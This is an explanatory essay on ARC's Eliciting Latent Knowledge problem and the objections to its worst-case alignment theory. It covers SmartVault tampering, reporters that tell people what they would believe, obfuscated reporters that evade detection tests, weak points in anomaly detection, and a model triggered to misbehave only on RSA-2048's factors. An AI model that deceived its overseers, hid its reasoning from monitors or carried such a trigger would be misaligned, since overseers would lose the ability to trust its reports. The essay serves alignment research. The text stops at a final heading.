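# Objections to Eliciting Latent Knowledge and to ARC's worst-case alignment theory

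## What ARC set out to do and why it insists on the worst case

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions truthfully from what it knows, even where people cannot check the answers. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed it in December 2021, and ARC's later theoretical work grew out of it. By ARC's unusual standard, a proposed training method fails if anyone can describe one plausible case in which it goes wrong. Critics have objected to both the problem and the standard.

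### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate it well, so an AI does. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera would show if the building carried them out. A search procedure tries many sequences, a second model trained on human judgments rates the forecast videos, and the system executes the sequence whose video gets the highest rating.

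Many of these plans are too intricate for people to follow. One of them might let a thief steal the diamond while a doctored camera feed shows it still on its pedestal, and the forecast video for that plan would look perfect. Extra cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than their own AI finds ways around them. They start instead from the observation that if the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, something inside it must reflect the doctoring. The task is to extract that information.

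The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it still answers correctly when they are not sure.

To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows mark which facts depend on which. Suppose people do too, but with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The reporter ARC wants, the direct translator, converts the predictor's nodes into the person's. It searches the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports which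 of the person's categories that position falls under. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Label people give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens to the diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
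| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind undetectable tampering | No reliable label | Gone | In the room |

The training data contain only situations like those in the top two rows. In every situation *x* that people can label correctly, the direct translator's answer *t*(*x*) equals the human simulator's answer *h*(*x*), so the two reporters have the same loss, the error score that training minimizes. More labels of the same kind will not separate them. Labeling mistakes favor the wrong reporter, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalized for being right. When the losses are tied, which reporter training produces depends on other factors, such as which is simpler or quicker to compute. If the predictor's concepts are remote enough from ours, the direct translator could be both more complex and slower to compute.

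The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the problem with the human simulator is its structure, not a desire to please its examiners. It reasons for itself, at about a human level, instead of looking up the answer in the predictor, so it would get hard questions wrong even if it were trying to answer honestly.

### One plausible failure is enough

ARC approaches the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail, specifying how the predictor works internally, how people answer questions, and which bad reporter the training could select. The builder can reply that the case is incoherent, or that training would select the good reporter after all. If neither reply succeeds, ARC rejects the method, even if the breaker hasn't shown that the case is likely.

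The rounds in the ELK report show how demanding this is. In one, the builder proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since that person knows about tampering that onlookers miss. The breaker responds with a reporter that uses human concepts more thoroughly than any one person does. It checks for every camera vulnerability the person could have thought of, so it gets all of these labels right, but it misses an attack that exploits physics no human knows.

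The builder might then have AI assistants teach people the physics. But gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments, may acquire knowledge with far less computation than any process of discovery that people can follow, and ARC requires a solution to be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the system without safeguards. Finally, the builder might search directly for whatever set of concepts predicts best and have people adopt it. The breaker points out that this set may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people who adopted it could no longer say where the diamond was. This problem leads ARC to ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to represent the world, and the task is to find what in a model's ontology corresponds to a given human concept.

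Since better data failed, the builder can try to penalize the human simulator for how it computes its answers. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, so one idea is to penalize reporters that read the late stages of the computation. The breaker responds with a thief who rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled but what will happen to the diamond is not, so a reporter can answer earlier by reporting what people will believe. The breaker defeats every method in the report, though Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computation time, combined with a clever enough dataset, might still be made to work.

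The ELK report insists on the worst case mainly because a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, perhaps with no clear warning, and leave too little time to develop another. Christiano had made a more general case earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for preventing serious misalignment depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalize, and he wanted one that would work however those facts turned out. He also thought the harder problem might be easier to work on. Inventing one story of failure is often quicker than measuring how an algorithm behaves in practice, and researchers can use extreme toy cases, because the method has to work there too.

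Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, and the ELK report gives his odds of a worst-case solution to ELK itself as perhaps 50%. At best, he expected a convincing argument for safety that had withstood some years of attempts to break it, rather than a proof, followed by far more applied work than the theory had taken. If the search failed, he hoped it would at least turn up a simple hard case in which misalignment seemed inevitable, which would show where the difficulty lay.

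Some readers complained that Christiano's failure stories feature networks unlike any real one, such as networks that simulate physics at a low level. He replied that capable models will probably take some steps resembling such simple reasoning, and that he knew of no alignment technique that worked *because* a model was messy. A technique that fails in the simple case is therefore unlikely to work in a messier one. He does reject stories that contradict themselves. In one, an AI predicts the world by simulating it in low-level physical detail, which is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of that world. But when he replaced the low-level physics with concepts that were merely alien to people, the same alignment difficulty came back.

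The breaker's scenario must be plausible, but this constraint is loose because "plausible" has no definition beyond the players' judgment, and Christiano concedes that the problem statement is very imprecise. ARC also acknowledges that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

### Only questions with clear answers

ARC narrows the problem by limiting what counts as a counterexample. To win a round, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew better. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies when a thief has carried the diamond away. ARC excludes questions without a clear answer, such as whether something an AI assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry. It also excludes questions that rest on a mistaken theory. If people who believe that bad air causes flu ask an AI that knows about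 viruses whether there was miasma at a party, ARC does not treat a poor answer as a counterexample. The diamond question still qualifies if the method of the theft is entirely beyond human comprehension. Ajeya Cotra explained in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report* that it is enough for people to understand the outcome.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to "know" something, and did not expect to be able to until they had solved the problem. They argue that existing methods fail in cases so clear that the definition makes no difference. They also think the narrow version could be enough for safety, because if an AI reliably keeps people safe and leaves them room to learn, people can settle the difficult questions later. In their view, if it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

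In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to take the builder's role and submit proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC had further counterexamples for all the main families of proposals, including a human simulator scrambled so that tests for human-like reasoning would not detect it.

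### From reporters to explanations

ARC has since dropped most of the approaches in the ELK report, as it notes in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It began to look for a general way to explain what a model does, instead of looking for a training method that favors the right reporter.

A *heuristic explanation* is a formal but unproved argument for why a model behaves as it does. It typically treats quantities as independent until there is a specific reason to connect them. It is supposed to be used by an algorithm rather than read by a human, so it may be as large and incomprehensible as the model.

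*Mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD) means flagging an output that a model produced for a different reason than its usual outputs. Christiano explains it with the diamond in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but that explanation no longer applies.

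*Low probability estimation* (LPE) means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman et al., 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by running the model on random inputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

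The same post introduces the *matching sampling principle* (MSP), ARC's conjecture that a model's average behavior can be estimated from its weights at least as well as by running it on samples. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the model's output. ARC conjectures that for every architecture, some estimator, given the weights and a short explanation of their structure, achieves an error at least as low in about the time those runs take.

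Two conditions keep this from being trivial. The estimator has to handle randomly chosen questions about the model, because otherwise the "explanation" could contain the answer. It must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined but which rules out assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) says that a closely related conjecture implies, for example, that it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

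By June 2026 these ideas formed a pipeline, which ARC researcher Michael Winer describes, speaking for himself, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would detect structure as it enters a model's weights during training and convert it into advice for an MSP-style estimator. It would use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophic behavior on the inputs the model will face, then train the model to lower that estimate. The pipeline also needs a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of good behavior. Winer lists MAD as optional and mostly deprioritized.

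In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, describes the program as a backup in case more conventional methods fail. It relies on two assumptions: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding them for neural networks is tractable, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

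Critics can accept the SmartVault as a fair picture of the danger and still reject ARC's program. They can deny that a worst-case solution exists, that the translation problem is well posed and as hard as ARC assumes, or that the theory can be applied to real models.

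## Whether a worst-case guarantee is possible for a learned system

There is no proof that ELK can be solved in the worst case, or that it can't. In the arguments against a solution, a few steps are theorems, one argument rests on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and much of the rest is researchers' intuition about what a computer could work out efficiently.

### How complex the translator has to be

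The simplest argument against a guarantee uses ARC's own premises. The ELK report allows the direct translator to be arbitrarily complex, but ARC wants a solution that adds little to the compute needed for training. If the translator has no size limit, no method with so little extra compute is guaranteed to find it, and ELK looks hopeless.

Christiano answers that a translator can be arbitrarily large and still be small relative to the predictor. If it always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, it grows without limit as predictors grow, but training the two together takes little more compute than training the predictor alone. He hopes for something like this because he informally counts a model as knowing a fact if its behavior depends on that fact in a way that lowers its loss. The predictor already contains the machinery that creates this dependence, so the translator shouldn't need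 to be more complex than that machinery, plus an amount that depends only on the complexity of the human's picture of the world.

This is an unproven hope, and it depends on a notion of knowledge that ARC left undefined. Christiano concedes that this is the main way in which ELK isn't well defined. He thinks the vagueness is a bigger problem for people who argue that ELK is impossible, since their arguments often involve cases where it's unclear whether the model knows. If someone finds an impossible case, he would want to refine the problem statement. That is a sensible way to run a research program, but it makes the guarantee only as strong as the definition of knowledge, because a model could do great damage without "knowing" that it was doing so.

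### A composite number that passes for prime

Christiano himself gives the best illustration of this danger in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* His example is the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a number *n* is prime. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, computes *aⁿ*, and checks whether dividing the result by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Primes always pass. Nearly all composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

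The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. If 3 does not divide *a*, then *a*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, so *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If 3 divides *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave remainder 0. The same reasoning works for 11, because 10 divides 560, and for 17, because 16 divides 560. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a*, and therefore 561 does too. Unlike a prime, which passes the test because it is prime, 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

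Suppose the SmartVault's predictor works like the Fermat test. It predicts that the camera will show the diamond, and every step of its computation comes out the same whether the diamond is there or a thief has doctored the feed. In ordinary situations, people take the picture to mean that the diamond is in the room, just as someone who sees a number pass the Fermat test assumes that it is prime. They then search for a plan that also meets a difficult extra condition. If few honest plans meet the condition and many dishonest ones do, the search will probably return a dishonest one. Similarly, someone who used only the Fermat test to look for a very rare kind of prime might find a Carmichael number instead.

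In this scenario, the predictor has no latent knowledge to elicit. As ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out, even perfect labels for every situation would not help, because gradient descent would have no efficient reporter to find. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, would run into the same obstacle. One could say this is not an ELK failure, since the model doesn't know about the tampering. Christiano responds that the AI would still be competently disempowering people, and that we should try to prevent this whatever we call it.

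ARC hoped that an efficient algorithm can always distinguish two sufficiently different mechanisms, which would rule this out. Primality testing offers some support. The Rabin–Miller test shows that 561 is composite with little extra work, by repeatedly halving the exponent. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, and so does dividing 2²⁸⁰, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 therefore also leaves remainder 1 (4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1. Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient methods could not tell apart.

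Still, he was skeptical. People had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first found a reliable way to distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. The stronger tests are more complex, and he saw no obvious way to derive them automatically from the weaker one, so gradient descent might find the Fermat test and nothing better. He was also wary of any claim about all circuits, since it would have implications for number theory and much else. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

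One of Christiano's fallbacks is to harden the sensors until tampering is more difficult than protecting the diamond. Another is to make accidental tampering practically impossible, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in whatever part of the system proposes plans. A third is to try to show that real models represent the world too well for their concept of "diamond" to resemble the Fermat test. Each fallback adds an assumption about sensors or models, as does the hope that AI systems will naturally learn human concepts, so the guarantee would hold in fewer cases than ARC wanted.

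The number 561 provably passes the Fermat test for every base. Sensor tampering might work in the same way, but this is a conjecture, and nobody has a real example.

### Scrambled reporters

Even if honest and dishonest reporters compute differently, the difference may be impossible to find. Several entrants in ARC's 2022 contest proposed identifying the human simulator by what it computes. Since it works out what a person would believe, it should be easy to convert into a model that predicts human behavior. One could train a second model on the reporter's internal activity and test how well that model predicts human behavior, or measure how much the reporter itself must change to predict it well.

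*ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the human simulator's reasoning is scrambled. The scrambled simulator gives the same answers as the unscrambled one, but it doesn't help predict people, because unscrambling it takes more work than training a model of human behavior from scratch. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's concepts, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler and faster than the direct translator. Training could then select it, and the proposed tests would not detect it.

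The extreme version of this is *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator rewrites a program into a form that computes the same function but is hard to analyze. It achieves indistinguishability if no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two equal-size programs that compute the same function. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe such obfuscation exists. That belief depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

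Both Winer and *ELK prize results* describe obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except its inputs and outputs, which is too strong. The definition guarantees only that an obfuscated program reveals nothing that another program of the same size, computing the same function, would keep hidden. If every such program reveals some secret, the obfuscated one may reveal it too. The definition also does not apply directly to the choice between ARC's two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator. They disagree about undetectable thefts, so they compute different functions, and the definition does not determine whether someone could tell them apart.

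The cryptography makes a narrower worry plausible, that a trained network could contain structure that no efficient analysis of its weights would recover. ARC doesn't need this extreme case, because simpler scrambling is enough to defeat the contest proposals. ARC has not shown that gradient descent would ever produce a scrambled reporter, but its own rules require only a plausible story of how it could.

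ARC's reply is to follow the network throughout training, which is the first step of its pipeline. Winer accepts that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless if someone had adversarially obfuscated them. But a network acquires its structure gradually, and ARC's estimator is supposed to be updated along with it, so that no one would need to deobfuscate the finished weights. For example, if the model learned a scientific fact that humans don't know and could use it in a dangerous plan, the estimator would incorporate that fact at the same time.

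Watching training works only if each piece is readable when it arrives, rather than already scrambled. Winer thinks that extracting everything during training is probably possible, but this is a judgment and not a result. ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial example of finding structure and using it as advice, and Winer says that continued failure to produce good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

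The monitoring also has to start when training does, which creates a practical problem. Companies usually train a base model to predict text from an enormous dataset, then fine-tune it for particular uses. Training the base model often takes most of the computation. A lab that only fine-tunes an old base model can record what changes during fine-tuning, but not how the model learned what it already knew. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, understood ARC's position to be that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the lab to train a new model from scratch. The lab would then have to repeat the most expensive stage of training, which is hard to reconcile with ARC's requirement that a solution be competitive.

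### Does every coincidence have a reason?

Watching training is useful only if there is an explanation to record. ARC is confident there is one because of the *no-coincidence principle*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal claim that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if they could not prove it. ARC regards a trained network as a similar case. Its loss is far lower than a random network's, so something about its structure should explain the difference. ARC's stronger conjecture is that such explanations are not much longer than the facts they explain.

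ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a precise version for reversible circuits, which are logic circuits built from gates that never merge two different inputs into one output. Take a circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, and call it surprising if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output, so the chance that none did would be

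(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet surprising circuits exist. One of them simply flips every bit, which turns all the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as circuits grow) that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and that behaves as follows:

- For every surprising circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the algorithm accept.
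- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle of a certain broad type has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's version is much weaker, because the algorithm may sometimes accept a circuit that is not surprising.

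The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself under a plausible extra assumption. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove the conjecture even if it is true. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while, though ARC's confidence in its overall agenda partly depends on the conjecture. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in ARC's sense and change direction.

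A proof of the conjecture would show that advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. Christiano had considered the search problem earlier, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He argued that explanations can be larger than models, which ruled out the simplest hope of searching for both in parallel. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The rules might take 200 bits to write down, while a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. But the pattern matters only if the grid is large enough for it to appear often by chance, and then a random search should find it about as quickly as it appears in the grid. So he conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no compelling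 counterexample.

Matolcsi offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the informal principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. The number of rows must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

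Mathematicians know how to construct 20 × 20 Hadamard matrices, but the obvious heuristic predicts that none exist. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill a 20 × 20 grid. Two random rows match in exactly half their positions with probability 0.176, and there are 190 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would be about 2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰, or roughly 2⁻⁷⁶. Known constructions explain many particular sizes, but nobody has a short reason why *every* multiple of 4 should work. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi finds it awkward for an alignment program to depend on this.

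The conjecture gained some support in 2026, though nobody settled it. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with several collaborators and the AI model Claude to find matrices for every remaining size up to 2,000, including 668, which had long been missing. Anyone can check the matrices with a few lines of code. But a finite list of examples can't prove a claim about all multiples of 4, and Alpöge's announcement did not explain how they found the matrices. The result therefore adds cases to explain without providing a general explanation. It doesn't refute ARC's principle, because, as Matolcsi notes, "simple" has no formal definition here. Nor does it bear directly on the circuit version, which is a separate claim.

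### A slow referee and a rare trigger

Matolcsi also doubts that explanations would help much in the worst case, even if ARC could find them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he considers a simplified problem that ARC often used. A trusted model is safe but very slow, and people train a faster model to give the same answers. They want an alarm that runs as quickly as the fast model and goes off when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. Any disagreement counts as an anomaly, so they don't have to define the term separately.

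Matolcsi's slow model is minimax search, which chooses a chess move by working through all possible continuations, and his fast model is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move. ARC had the vague idea of finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the slow model, in order to notice when the network deliberately plays a bad move. Matolcsi cannot imagine what in the network would correspond to steps of an exhaustive search, and he considers the task clearly infeasible.

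That is a strong intuition, but it isn't an impossibility proof. As he acknowledges, the network solves the same problem as the search, so the right parts of it might in principle be enough to predict the search's answer. Christiano has since said that ARC expects to explain everything about purely computational systems, including how much losing a queen lowers a network's chance of winning. The matching sampling principle would not provide the alarm by itself. Under that principle, a method should do as well as sampling in about the same time, but even a single run of exhaustive minimax on chess would take far too long.

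Matolcsi's other case, in *Low Probability Estimation*, is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Those factors would have an astronomically small probability of appearing in any test inputs people construct beforehand, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to train against. ARC acknowledges the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

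The example depends on factoring remaining hard for now. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but Tangermann (2026) notes in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no company had publicly announced a way to break RSA. If someone factored the number, developers could include the factors in their tests, but the trigger could instead be another puzzle whose answer is hard to find and easy to check.

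## Whether a model's concepts can be translated into ours

ARC's direct translator converts a model's concepts into human ones. Some critics think this would require information about human values that ARC's training data leave out. Others suspect that a model's concepts won't differ from ours in the way ARC is preparing for, because minds that study the same world tend to settle on the same concepts.

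### Stretching a concept to new cases

Alex Flint and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, ask what would follow if someone solved ELK. They start with a yes-or-no question that has an objective answer, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of easy cases that people can recognize and answer perfectly. A method must use these cases to train a reporter that meets two requirements. The reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set, since otherwise it could memorize the easy answers and answer no to everything else.

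Gains of one extra case can accumulate. Because the reporter is always right when it outputs yes, people can add the new case to the training data as if they had labeled it themselves. They then train another predictor, apply the method again, and gain another case. If they keep all the reporters and answer yes whenever any of them outputs yes, they still never answer yes wrongly. If they can always find a predictor whose computation contains what the next reporter needs, the process can stop only when no cases are left, and they then have an oracle that answers the question correctly everywhere. Flint and colleagues prove that any stopping point would be such an oracle, but not that the process ever reaches one.

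They think this oracle would have to know too much. People revise their concepts when they meet something unfamiliar, and the revision depends on what they want the concept for. For example, a paragliding event separated licensed from unlicensed pilots, and a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. The organizers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to their goals.

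In another example, from the discussion of the post, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its reversed biology can't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to the diamond in the vault. The geometric change is identical, but people value different things in dogs and in diamonds. ARC deliberately uses objective training questions so that the system doesn't have to learn human values. Flint and colleagues therefore ask how a reporter could know that it may extend "in the vault" to a mirrored diamond but shouldn't extend "healthy" to a mirrored dog. They think the reporter would need to understand human values whether it knows when to stop extending a concept or goes on extending it forever.

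Flint and colleagues believe that no automatic method can translate a model's concepts into ours from a finite set of easy cases, but they found no formal proof that this is impossible. They also don't rule out people studying a model piece by piece and working out the translation themselves.

One commenter showed a gap in the iteration using another of the post's examples, a reporter that judges whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains only essays of under 100,000 characters. The reporter can handle a slightly longer essay that ends in a space by deleting the space and judging the rest. In the next round it can handle an essay that ends in two spaces, then three. It can gain new cases forever without reaching an essay that is difficult in any interesting way. The reply conceded that the argument may need a much stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed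 share of the remaining cases each time, though a reporter could be very useful without meeting it.

The iteration also requires every new yes to be right. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, 1,000 additions would all be correct about 37% of the time. Flint and colleagues suggest accepting a yes only when several reporters, trained on different kinds of sensor, agree. Another commenter pointed out that these reporters could still make the same mistakes.

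The step from the oracle to human values is weaker still. Commenters noticed that the set of allowed cases shifts during the argument. At first it includes only cases where the question has a clear answer, but by the end the oracle is supposed to answer in cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in these cases. A planner looking for a clear yes would then choose plans that leave the diamond unmistakably safe, so the classification of the odd cases wouldn't matter. This is close to ARC's own position, which excludes questions without clear answers.

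The reporter would still have to recognize which cases are ambiguous. One commenter thought that ordinary methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs might be enough. If every licensed pilot in the training data was also experienced, the system could decline to judge a pilot who has only a license or only experience. The reply was that a diamond in a new position is unfamiliar too, and the reporter should still judge that case, so it has to notice the kinds of novelty that people care about. This requirement doesn't show that ELK is impossible, because human labels aren't the only source of information. A predictor trained on a world full of people and their pets may well have learned what people value in a dog.

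### Nanobots and half-finished tampering

Mechanistic anomaly detection has the same problem, because it requires deciding whether an output came about for the usual reason. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, imagines a set of examples in which an AI guards the diamond and nobody uses nanobots. Later, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal it. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras show a diamond because there is one, but the explanation now involves physics absent from the examples. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary based on the examples alone would classify this rescue as normal and camera tampering as an anomaly.

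His colleagues agreed that such events would probably set off false alarms. Matolcsi expected false alarms constantly, perhaps whenever a robber brought a different kind of drill, while the others thought only stranger events would cause them. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to test.

ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that half-finished tampering can make the cameras disagree. It assumes the predictor could forecast what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. If the AI carried out only half of an honest defense, the robber might get the diamond, but all the cameras would show an empty pedestal. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond while another showed that it was gone. ARC would therefore treat a plan as suspicious if carrying out some part of it would make the cameras disagree,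 so nobody would have to decide whether nanobots were normal.

The test fails when the robber also tampers with the cameras. An honest AI then has to protect the cameras as well as the diamond, and if only half of that defense is carried out, the robber doctors some cameras but not others. The cameras disagree, so the test rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The test may also miss a guilty plan if the AI hires people to do the tampering, because removing part of the plan might stop all the tampering. Every camera would then be accurate, so they would agree. ARC hoped to solve this by removing parts of the explanation for what the cameras show, instead of physical actions. Matolcsi never understood how that would work and knew of no concrete proposal, which worried him more than the tampering robber did.

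### Concepts that many minds might share

ARC would have less to worry about if capable models used human concepts anyway. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims: that many different minds in the same world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people use, and that they mostly consist of information that stays relevant far from its source.

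Wentworth's favorite example, which he repeats in *The Plan - 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each time two molecules collide, uncertainty about their velocities grows, so an observer who doesn't know the starting state perfectly soon loses track of everything except a few quantities, such as total energy, number of molecules and volume. A superintelligence would have to summarize the gas the same way, however strange its mind. He also points to babies, who can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are too many possible ways to sort images into apples and non-apples for babies to find the right one by elimination, so they must already have some sense of which things are worth naming.

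If Wentworth is right, a predictor probably contains something close to "diamond", and the translation might be short. ARC never ruled this out. Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model would think in terms of vibrating strings while people think in terms of particles. They were more worried about "messy" mismatches, in which part of a model's thinking corresponds to nothing a person would recognize as a concept. In 2021 they thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation, and that this might get worse as models surpassed people. They didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

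In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth proposes to understand abstraction well enough to find a good goal among an AI's internal concepts, then redirect the AI's planning toward it. He would still have to identify the right concept inside the model, which is much of what ELK requires, and he doesn't present his natural abstraction hypothesis as a refutation of ELK. He expected natural abstraction basically to hold, but gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary training would then be enough to align an AI.

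Wentworth has written separate posts on his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and with Christiano. Neither post discusses ELK. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction. If human concepts could not be faithfully translated into an AI's, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable, because people could not give the AI an instruction that meant the same thing to both. He thinks there is a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

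Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and he includes human values among these. By that standard, the location of a diamond is among the easier concepts to translate. Whether people are safe and well would be harder, and ARC ultimately needs to answer that too.

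Wentworth and Christiano disagree about whether checking work is easier than producing it. Wentworth thinks most household goods have flaws that their buyers don't notice. For example, a desk and screen may slowly give someone a sore neck. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with similarly hidden flaws, and he puts the chance that Christiano is basically right at approximately zero. A commenter on Christiano's side objected that Wentworth had changed the claim, because checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. The commenter argued that a buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws would still find it harder to build a better one. Whoever is right, the dispute gives no reason to think ELK is unnecessary, and if anything, people who can't check an AI's work have more need of an honest reporter.

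### What a shared concept guarantees

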